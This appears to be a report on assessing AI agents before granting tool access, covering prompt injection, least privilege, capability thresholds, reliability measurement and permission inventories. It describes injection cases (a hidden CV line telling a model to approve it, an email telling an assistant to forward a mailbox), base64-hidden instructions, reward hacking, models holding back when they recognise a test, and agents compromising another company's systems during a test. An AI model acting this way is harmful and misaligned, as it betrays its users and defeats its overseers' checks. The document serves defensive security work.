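# What a security programme must know about an AI system before giving it tools

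## What has to be known before an AI system is given tools

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own it can explain how to pay an invoice but can't pay it. To let a model do such things, developers connect it to *tools*, which are functions that read from or act on another system, such as a mailbox, a database or a command line. A model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out with tools is an *agent*. Organisations now use agents to write software, answer customers, search records and look after computers.

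An AI system's errors can do more harm once it has tools. If a chatbot gets a supplier's bank details wrong, a person may still catch the mistake, but an agent may already have sent the money. A security assurance programme (the people and procedures that decide whether a system is safe enough to put into service, and on what evidence) therefore needs to know certain things about an agent before connecting it to anything important. The *developer*, the organisation that trains the model, has some of this knowledge, and the *deployer*, which connects the model to tools and puts it to work, has the rest.

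### The path of a tool call

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to find the latest invoice from a printing firm and check it against the order. Between the worker and the model sits the *harness*, the software that supplies the model's instructions, memory and tools and executes its calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of documentation for people who build on the company's Claude models, describes the traffic between harness and model as a loop. For the invoice it would run roughly like this:

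1. The harness sends the model one long text. It contains the deployer's standing instructions, the worker's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the form its inputs must take.
2. The model produces a structured request with the name of a tool (a mail search, say) and the inputs for it (the name of the printing firm). Then it stops. Nothing has happened in the mailbox yet, because the model never runs anything itself.
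3. The harness runs the search. This is where credentials enter: the mail server answers only requests that carry a valid key or token, and the harness attaches one that the deployer stored beforehand.
4. The harness adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model. This is where untrusted text enters, since the results contain whatever the senders of those emails chose to write.
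5. The model either requests another tool, perhaps to look up the order, or writes its answer. The loop runs until the model stops requesting tools.

Step 4 affects every later step. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks about the weather without naming a place. The model calls a location tool, the tool returns San Francisco, and the model puts San Francisco into its call to a weather tool. Agents are useful largely because returned content can steer their next action, but this also lets anyone who can write into that content try to steer them. The mail server offers no protection because it checks the key, which is equally valid whether the idea for the call came from the worker or from a line in somebody's email.

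Some calls also bypass the deployer's code. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and code execution on its own servers, and the model may go through several rounds of these before the deployer's application receives anything. The application usually receives a record of these calls after they have run. So a deployer can inspect the mail search before it takes effect, but can't inspect a web search in the same way.

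### Prompt injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. He instructed it to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore those directions and produce a taunt. GPT-3 produced the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick it. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem *prompt injection*. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

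An attacker does not need access to the AI system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. In the invoice example, anyone who can get an email into the search results could try the same thing, with a line telling the assistant to forward the rest of the mailbox.

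This problem resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a name, and the database runs it. The cure is to send the query and the user's input separately, so that the database engine can never treat the input as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but in April 2023 he added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. The reason, according to David C, is that a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates commands from other text. Developers can train a model to favour its proper instructions, but he considers this to reduce the risk of an attack without eliminating it. He advises designers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged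 program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them. If the model has tools, he says, the worst case is equivalent to giving the attacker those tools directly.

That is an upper limit. It can't be used to estimate how often an attack succeeds against a particular model, which somebody has to measure.

### Ability, permission and failure

Whether an agent is safe to deploy depends on what the model can do, what the deployed system is allowed to do, and how it goes wrong. People tend to treat these as one question, but each needs different evidence, and different people often hold it.

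Ability is mostly a property of the model. A *capability* is something the model can do under some prompting and tooling, whether or not anyone wants it to. The model's *capability boundary* is the range of tasks and conditions beyond which it stops performing reliably, or at all. Its *reliability* is how often it gets a task right over repeated attempts under realistic variation. Ability also depends on the tools. Anthropic publishes definitions for a few common tools, such as the command line and the text editor, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with those definitions. According to the company, the model calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. A score for the model with one set of tools may therefore not apply to another.

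A security programme grants permission to a *deployed system*, which consists of the model, harness, tools, credentials, data and human approvers as they operate together in one setting. The programme needs to know the system's *effective authority*, meaning everything it can actually read, change or send through its tools, credentials, network and the trust that other systems place in it. The standard rule for setting that authority is *least privilege*, which gives each component only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it.

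A *failure mode* is a distinct way the system can go wrong, with a cause, an effect and some means of detecting it. One example is prompt injection, and another is misreading an ambiguous request, which involves no attacker.

One of the answers can easily be reassuring when another is not, as in a scenario from five-country guidance issued in May 2026 by ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, and its partner agencies. An organisation gives an agent write access across the file system so that it can install security patches. An insider with no special IT rights asks the agent to apply a patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agent would have done well on a test of ability, since the model can install patches and delete files on request. A list of permissions would have shown write access, which patching does need, and a hurried reviewer might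 have approved it. Neither check would have shown that the agent takes orders from people who should not be giving them, or that it can delete the evidence of an intrusion.

The three also affect one another. A more capable model can bring new failures, so a deployer who swaps one in has to look at the failures again even if no permission has changed. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that a larger model can often read text in base64, a scheme that encodes data as strings of letters and digits. An attacker can use base64 to hide instructions from human readers, and a larger model may follow instructions that a smaller one couldn't read. The same team, at Microsoft, tested the company's Phi-3 models and found that the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions. The team warns that this may also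 make a model easier to talk out of its safety training.

### Where the requirement comes from

The oldest part of the requirement is least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user on a shared computer should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. The rule can be applied without judging whether a program is well written, which makes it attractive for models that nobody fully understands. But someone has to be able to say what the job requires, and that is harder when an agent picks its own steps.

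The word "capability" can also cause misunderstanding. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access some object, which makes it a permission. AI researchers use the word for an ability. A security team and a model team can therefore agree on "limiting capabilities" when one means permissions and the other means abilities.

Much later, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that anyone who releases a trained model attach a one- or two-page document. It would give the model's intended uses, the uses outside its scope, and its measured performance, with separate figures for different conditions and groups of people. They were thinking of products like commercial face recognition, whose systematic errors were discovered only after companies had deployed them. In one sample entry, they warn against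 using a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens, a limit a deployer would want to know. But their two worked cards cover detectors of smiling faces and toxic comments, which only return a label, and the proposed card has no section for credentials or access.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) shifted the focus from the model to the setting in which it is used. It is the central part of a voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, now under revision. Under its Map function, an organisation documents the system's knowledge limits and how people will oversee its output, then sets the scope of use based on the system's capability and context. It also maps the risks of every component, including third-party software and data. By the end, the organisation should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead, though NIST leaves it to the organisation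 to decide how much is enough.

The Microsoft report already mentioned addresses this most directly. In it, Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from *red teaming*, which is testing in which people or programs play the adversary and try to make a system do harm. The first lesson is to understand what the system can do and where it is applied. They advise testers to start from the harm that could follow in the real world and work backwards to the routes an attacker might take. The setting matters as much as the model, since the same model poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

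That lesson came from experience with more than 80 operations on over 100 Microsoft products between 2021 and October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues were reporting on their own company's products, and they made no controlled comparison between operations that began with such an understanding and operations that began without it. Most of the examples were also not agents in the present sense. The five case studies concern an image-reading model, an automated phone scam, a chatbot with a distressed user, an image generator and a video-processing service with an outdated component. The report also describes one operation involving something closer to an agent, in which the team used injected prompts to discover internal functions, generate a script that called them, and extract private data. The lesson seems sound as advice to testers on where to spend their time, but a further argument is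 needed to make it a condition that every deployer must meet before granting access.

### How much knowledge is enough

Under a strict reading of the requirement, a deployer gives a model no tools until someone thoroughly understands the model. This is appealing when actions are hard to reverse, because the deployer could otherwise discover a failure mode only after the agent has deleted records.

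However, nobody could satisfy this reading if it were taken literally. Bullwinkel and colleagues hold that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, and that a designer must assume a model will produce arbitrary output once it has read untrusted input. Saltzer and Schroeder had already noted that, even with ordinary software, nobody can show that a system prevents all unauthorised use without showing that they have anticipated every possible threat. The requirement is also circular, because much of what a deployer wants to know is how the model behaves with tools, and the only way to find out is to give it some, if only in an isolated test environment. A defender of the strong reading can reasonably reply that "thoroughly" should mean "well enough for this tool and this task", but that makes the requirement much weaker.

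On the weak reading, a deployer may give a model tools only after someone has recorded what is known and unknown about it and has bounded the unknown. Bounding the unknown means using something outside the model to limit the harm if it turns out badly, such as a read-only credential, a spending cap, or a person who must approve each payment. For example, a deployer that does not know how often the invoice assistant would follow instructions in a hostile email may still give it tools, provided that the deployer records the gap and does not let the assistant send email or make payments. NIST supports the recording requirement, since it tells organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure.

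The weak reading also has problems, because the bound is itself a claim about the system and can be wrong. Even an assistant that can only read mail and write summaries could expose its user to harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues use an almost identical system to show how an injected email could place a malicious link in front of the user. Nobody can list unknowns that nobody has thought of, so the bound has to hold whatever the model does. For some uses, no tolerable bound exists. David C concludes that if the system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor place for a language model at all. In those cases, under both readings, the tools should be withheld.

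A programme can apply only the weak reading, which leaves open where most of the effort should go. Some would first measure the model's abilities and limits, because a deployer can hardly choose sensible restrictions for a system whose abilities nobody has tested. Others would restrict access so tightly that any damage stays small whatever the model can do. Red teamers tend to focus on the assembled system, because many failures appear only when the model, tools and data run together. ASD's ACSC and its partners, among others, would start with low-risk tasks and widen access in stages, under human supervision, as the programme gains experience.

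## The case for measuring the model's abilities and limits first

The main argument for measuring first is that a tool's risk depends on the model that uses it. A deployer might let an agent run commands on a server from an ordinary account without administrator rights. If the model can only follow installation instructions, this permission is modest, because the operating system keeps ordinary accounts away from most of what matters. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to get from an ordinary account to root, the account that controls the whole machine. The same permission could give that model control of the server.

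Restricting a model's access doesn't remove the need to measure its abilities, because the restrictions themselves rest on assumptions about those abilities. A separate account, a firewall or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) contains a model only if the model can't break out of it. A model that can pursue a plan for hours could also do far more damage with a mailbox before someone checks on it than one that loses track of its task after ten minutes. A deployer can also overestimate a model and give it work that it gets wrong.

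AI developers act on this view when their safety frameworks tie safeguards to measured ability. It also suits government institutes that test models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute developed Inspect, open-source software for running such tests, and METR (2026), a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, has moved its own tests to it.

### Thresholds that decide who gets access

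A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for cybersecurity, including High and Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. According to The Machine Herald's *OpenAI Introduces Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI also launched a scheme that required identity checks for access to its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities.

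A model reaches Critical if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In August 2026, while still testing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It acted before it had a final answer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had begun using isolated test environments and restricting network and tool access while it developed its more capable models.

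Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra got its own code to run far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it also built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a file. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had met the threshold.

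That conclusion led OpenAI to restrict access to the model's advanced cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company released the model two days later, but planned to give those capabilities first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users get a model trained to refuse harmful cyber requests, with monitoring as a further safeguard. The model doesn't refuse all of them. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

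The threshold also affects deployers whose products have nothing to do with hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported a warning from OpenAI that the safeguards may mistakenly flag legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action, but a task running through the API, the interface other companies' software uses, stops. A company that builds its invoice assistant on Astra should therefore test how often the safeguards stop its tasks.

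The Astra case is good evidence that measured ability can govern access in practice, but weaker evidence that a deployer can rely on the result, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and made the judgement. The threshold also concerns severe harm to well-defended systems, and a model far below it can still delete a company's records if it has permission.

### A ceiling and a floor

A model's harmful abilities and its useful ones need different tests. A deployer wants an upper bound on harmful ability, which is the most the model could do if someone tried hard to make it, and a lower bound on useful work, which is the performance the deployer can count on every day.

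Repeated attempts make a model more likely to succeed at a harmful task at least once, but less likely to succeed at a useful task every time. Suppose a model breaks into a test server in 5% of runs. A tester who ran it once would probably see a failure and might feel reassured. But an attacker who could try 50 times would have a 92% chance of getting in at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. In useful work, each further attempt is another chance to fail. Researchers therefore use two scores. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits harmful ability, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, suits dependability.

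Finding the upper bound requires *elicitation*, the effort to draw out the most a model can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR does this. METR first tries the model on a small development set of tasks, where it chooses a harness and fixes failures unrelated to ability, such as a tool that returns errors. It then runs the model on a separate, larger test set, so that tuning to tasks the testers have already seen can't inflate the score. Afterwards it checks whether the model ran out of its budget of text before it could finish.

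The harness can affect a model's score. When METR compared Inspect with its older software, two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on the older software. On a later, larger set of tasks, the differences were very small. A deployer who sees a model fail at something dangerous in one harness still can't be sure it would fail in another. Safeguards can also hide ability, which is presumably why OpenAI reported Astra's exploit results with Daybreak Blue access rather than in the default configuration.

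A successful break-in proves that the model is capable of one, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers chose poor prompts or that the model recognised the test and held back. Any claimed upper bound on the model's abilities is therefore always provisional, and it is sensible to plan for abilities somewhat beyond the best result anyone has obtained.

To measure the lower bound, the tester should use the same harness, settings and instructions as the deployed system, and should not help the agent when it gets stuck. The upper bound needs a separate run, because a score obtained after a week of expert tuning will overstate what an office gets in everyday use, while the office's score will understate what an attacker could get.

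### Running the tests

The test tasks should come from the intended use. The assistant that checks invoices against orders should be tested on real past requests, including awkward ones such as two invoices with the same number, an order changed by telephone, or a supplier with new bank details. Published benchmarks leave out much of this. METR's tasks, for example, are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks.

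Somebody also has to check a benchmark's answer key for errors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team kept only the other 26. The agents' accuracy then rose significantly, and their confidence in their own work proved better justified than it had seemed.

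The tester then varies the conditions, starting with tools and autonomy. The tester might run the same invoices with a read-only mail search, then with a tool that drafts payments for approval, and then, using dummy accounts, with one that pays without approval. The tester can also introduce small disturbances. Rabanser and colleagues had another model reword each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats in the data that tools returned. All of these happen sooner or later in a real deployment. For example, a supplier's software update can change a date format overnight.

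Each combination then needs repeated runs with the same model version and harness, because the agent may take a different path each time.

A pass or fail mark leaves out much of what these runs reveal. An assistant may match the invoice correctly but also send the supplier an unrequested email. It may find the mismatch but report the wrong amount, which is at least partly useful. The tester should therefore score task performance separately from harm. Rabanser and colleagues weighted each rule violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its severity. To calculate safety, they multiplied the chance of a violation by the average severity and subtracted the result from one. They left this score out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look fine in an average.

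Successful runs also need inspection, because a model can satisfy the scoring program without doing the task properly. METR looks for this behaviour, called *reward hacking*. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR settles the score.

Finally, the tester looks for the point where performance drops. The assistant might do well with one invoice and one order but mix up amounts when a thread contains six of each. That drop marks part of its capability boundary, and the deployer can keep the permitted task safely within it. An overall average of 93% would not show which threads the assistant handles well and which it handles poorly.

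### What a number of runs can establish

The number of runs needed depends on how rare failures must be. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still compatible with seeing no failures, at 95% confidence. For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*.

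| Runs with no failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system that completes 300 test runs without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 1%. At that rate, an assistant that handles 1,000 invoices a month would get about ten wrong. If one of the 300 runs fails, the rate could be as high as about 1.6%.

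Short tests are much weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. A team that requires eight successes in eight runs before launch would approve an agent with a true success rate of 90% about 43% of the time, since 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. If an organisation then needed eight jobs in a row done correctly, the same agent would fail at least one of them about 57% of the time.

Errors also add up within a task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and any error ruins the result, it will complete a 20-step task only 82% of the time. To complete the task 99% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

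All of these figures assume independence, meaning that the outcome of one run or step doesn't affect the odds of success on the next. This assumption often fails for agents. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. In an extreme version of this pattern, an agent with a 90% success rate would always succeed on nine tasks in ten and always fail on the tenth. Its chance of succeeding in all eight of eight runs on a randomly chosen task would be 90%, rather than the 43% calculated by assuming independence.

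This kind of clustering also makes repeated runs less informative. Suppose the 300 clean runs cover 30 tasks, with ten runs each. If the agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the tester has only 30 observations, and the limit is about 10% rather than 1%. Repeated runs show how consistent the agent is on the tested tasks, but the tester needs more varied tasks to learn how it will do on other work.

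The 20-step figure doesn't account for agents' ability to notice and repair mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's main measure, attributes much of the recent progress to greater reliability and to models' ability to adapt to mistakes. An agent that searches for the wrong order number may see the empty result and try again. It can't take back a payment it has sent, so the calculation fits irreversible steps better than searches.

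These calculations all assume that the test cases are a fair sample of future cases. They don't apply to attacks, because an attacker looks for a case where the model fails.

### METR's time horizons

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known attempt to find where performance drops. It measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate. It then runs an agent on each task several times and fits a curve to the results. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times in five.

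The curve has two parameters. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the predicted chance of success is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). When β is small the curve is shallow, and the two horizons lie far apart.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's first estimates for the model, which Anthropic released in November 2025. They put the length of task it could complete at 4 hours 49 minutes with a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes with an 80% success rate. The 50% figure was a record at the time, while the 80% figure was about the same as for older models. A manager who read only the 50% figure might have given the model half a day's work, although the 80% figure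 suggested that it would fail at about one in five tasks of even half an hour.

The estimates are also imprecise. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave the 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The same month, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, which moved the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes and narrowed the interval to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them.

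Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons probably comes from the shape of the curve. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour (METR, 2026). The model occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the formula can fit such failures only by making the whole curve shallower. When METR replaced all the results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, but the 50% horizon fell to nine hours even though the altered results were strictly better. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

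A security programme would usually want a much higher success rate than 80%. Extending the first Opus 4.5 curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is too unreliable to use, because it depends almost entirely on the part of the curve that fits worst. METR says nobody can estimate horizons at 99% without much larger and better benchmarks. Such a benchmark would need around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, which agrees with the 3/*n* rule, and well under 1% of the tasks could contain errors.

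METR itself says that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean that people can delegate shorter tasks to the model. Some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. An invoice assistant that clicks through a supplier's website could therefore be far less able than its model's software horizon suggests.

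Drawing on data from inside OpenAI, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that the length of real research tasks completed at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour work a program can mark right or wrong. METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

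### Whether agents are becoming more reliable

A time horizon combines how many tasks an agent can do at all with how steadily it does them, and a deployer would like to know each separately. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure the two separately by testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and the 165 general-assistant tasks in GAIA, which involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the models' temperature, which controls random variation in their output, to zero wherever the developer allowed it.

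The researchers calculated twelve scores in four groups. Consistency is whether repeated runs agree, and robustness is whether performance holds up under rewording, faults and changes of format. Predictability is whether the agent's confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how badly.

The score for consistent outcomes measures something different from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its runs at a task, the task scores (2*p* − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, and three in five score only 0.04. No successes also score 1, because the agent has been consistent. Two agents with 60% accuracy can therefore get very different scores. One may always succeed on the same 60% of tasks, so the deployer can route the others to a person. The other may succeed 60% of the time on every task, so no task is safe to give it unchecked.

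Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose substantially. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models handled failing tools well but varied widely in how they handled a reworded request. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task. Safety improved, with the newest models breaking rules much less often. The most common violation on τ-bench was an incorrect charge or refund, which matters to anyone planning to connect an agent to payments.

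Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough to be always right would also be reliable, but point out that current models are far from that on realistic tasks. Their evidence supports them, but 26 tasks are very few. If each task counts as a single observation, an agent that passed all 26 could still have a true failure rate of about 11%. The team also used only one harness per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge safety violations. The study is better evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge than of how reliable any particular agent is.

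They recommend something close to the measure-first view. An organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from an isolated pilot into production, and the minimum should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but unacceptable when nobody does. They also warn that good scores are necessary but not sufficient, and that developers could learn to raise the scores without fixing the failures.

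### Why measurement can't quite come first

Measuring a model's abilities first is hard at the pace new models are released. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its version 1.1 suite. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. A deployer may therefore find no current upper bound on a model's abilities.

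The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies conclude in their guidance that security risks are difficult to assess fully before deployment, because agents may chain tools together in ways nobody foresaw and complex models can surprise even their creators. A partial measurement still seems better than a guess, so this isn't a reason to skip measuring first. But because the measurement is partial, a good score can't be the only condition for access.

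Testing for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the early evidence about Astra as one reason for strengthening containment during training. The other reason it gives is an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test of tool use has to give the model tools, so some restrictions must be in place before anyone knows the upper limit of its abilities. Whoever sets them has to assume that the model may be more capable than its scores so far suggest.

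## The case for restricting access whatever the model can do

If testers can't find the upper limit of a model's abilities, a deployer has good reason not to let safety depend on that limit. People who would start by restricting access assume that somebody will eventually talk the model into misusing every permission it has, so they grant only permissions under which the worst result is still tolerable.

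The argument for restricting access is that fixed checks are more predictable than a model's behaviour. A model's behaviour is probabilistic, so it may refuse an instruction in one run and follow it in the next, and an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until it works. A payment system that checks an account number against a list returns the same result every time, whatever an email says.

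The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, applies this distinction to the parts of an agent in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), which divides the controls into four layers. At the model layer, developers train the model to favour its proper instructions over those in untrusted content. The system layer holds the sandbox, the limits on files and network connections, and classifiers that try to spot attacks. The harness manages memory and the flow of tool calls, so it is a natural place to log and block actions. The tool layer covers the functions the agent calls, which often come from third parties.

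According to the Forum, the model and harness layers fail in ways that are hard to predict, while conventional deterministic controls suit the execution environment and tool access. Those controls can also determine how far damage spreads. A prompt injection that achieves little against a tightly sandboxed agent could lead to stolen data if the agent had broad file access and stored credentials. The Forum still recommends classifiers as a supplement, because deterministic controls alone may reduce the agent's usefulness too much.

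Classifiers make a poor main defence because even a 5% miss rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since 95% is a failing grade in web security.

Controls outside the model also work regardless of why the model misbehaves. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, points out that a hidden instruction in an email and a backdoor trained into the model both end in a proposed tool call. If that call is a payment to an unknown account, software that blocks such payments will stop it in either case, even though detecting such backdoors is an unsolved problem.

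His measurements suggest how much a deployer's security would depend on its choice of model without access restrictions. When he disguised unauthorised requests as necessary steps in the user's task, 12 inexpensive models attempted the unauthorised action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. These figures come from his own benchmark and count attempts, which the test environment blocked. Still, a company that relies on the model as its main defence could triple its exposure by switching to a cheaper one.

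### The permission inventory

On this view, the most important document in a security programme is the *permission inventory*, a record of what each tool lets the agent read, change and send. Suppose a firm builds an invoice agent that reads the shared accounts mailbox, queries supplier records, drafts payments and sends mail. The inventory would have an entry for each of the four tools. The entry for drafting payments might look like this:

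| Field | What to record | Entry for the payment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | The function, its supplier, its version and its description | Payment drafting 3.2, built in-house |
| Identity used | The account or token the tool presents to other systems | The agent's own service account |
| Data readable | Everything the tool can return | Supplier names, account numbers, open balances |
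| State changeable | Everything the tool can create, alter or delete | Creates drafts; the payment system automatically releases drafts of £500 or less |
| Outbound channels | Every route by which data or money can leave | Bank transfers, and the payment reference, which the payee can read |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo the effect, and how quickly | A clerk can cancel a draft, but nobody can reliably recall a released payment |
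| Rate and value limits | The most the tool can do per action and per period | £500 per payment, 40 payments an hour |
| Owner | The person who answers for the tool and can switch it off | Head of accounts payable |
| Expiry | The date when access ends unless the owner renews it | 31 March |

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends that companies keep a similar but shorter list for each agent: its owner and business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The extra fields in this report's list let a company calculate a worst case and notice when an entry is out of date.

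A tool's version matters because tools change after approval. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector a write action, and advises companies to keep the new action blocked until its owner has reviewed it. The tool's description matters because the model reads it when choosing a tool, so an attacker who can edit it can plant instructions there. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools, that records a hash of each tool's description at approval. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if the text is edited.

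If the agent used a clerk's login, it could do everything the clerk can, and the logs wouldn't show which of them had acted. OpenAI recommends giving the agent a separate identity and short-lived credentials that work only for a specific resource and action. It also recommends keeping credentials out of the text the model reads, which prevents the model from leaking them.

It is easy to misjudge whether a tool's effects can be undone. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) sorts tools into three levels of risk. Low-risk tools typically only read data or do something trivial to undo, medium-risk tools make bounded or reversible changes, and high-risk tools include destructive writes and bulk exports. This is sensible as a start, but OpenAI points out that a disclosure can't always be undone, even when the agent has changed nothing. A tool that reads suppliers' bank details one at a time should not get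 a low rating merely because it is read-only.

An inventory that nobody enforces will soon be wrong. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes using one file as both the inventory and the access control. Administrators maintain the file, which maps groups of users and agents to tools, and keep its full edit history. The gateway checks the file when it shows a caller the available tools, and again when the caller tries to use one. A model that tries to use a tool not assigned to its groups gets an error.

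### Why effective authority exceeds the list of tools

A list of tool names would understate what the invoice agent can do. One of its tools only drafts payments, but the firm's payment system releases small drafts without human approval, so the agent can in effect make small payments. The people who approved the tool may never have seen the payment system setting that allows this.

The agent may also inherit access that nobody meant to give it. For example, its service account might belong to a finance group that has had access to payroll files for years. If the agent had a general file tool, it could read those files.

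A permission granted for a one-week data migration will outlast the migration unless someone removes it, so every permission needs an expiry date. Removal can also be incomplete. OpenAI notes that stopping a task may leave another service with a working token, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

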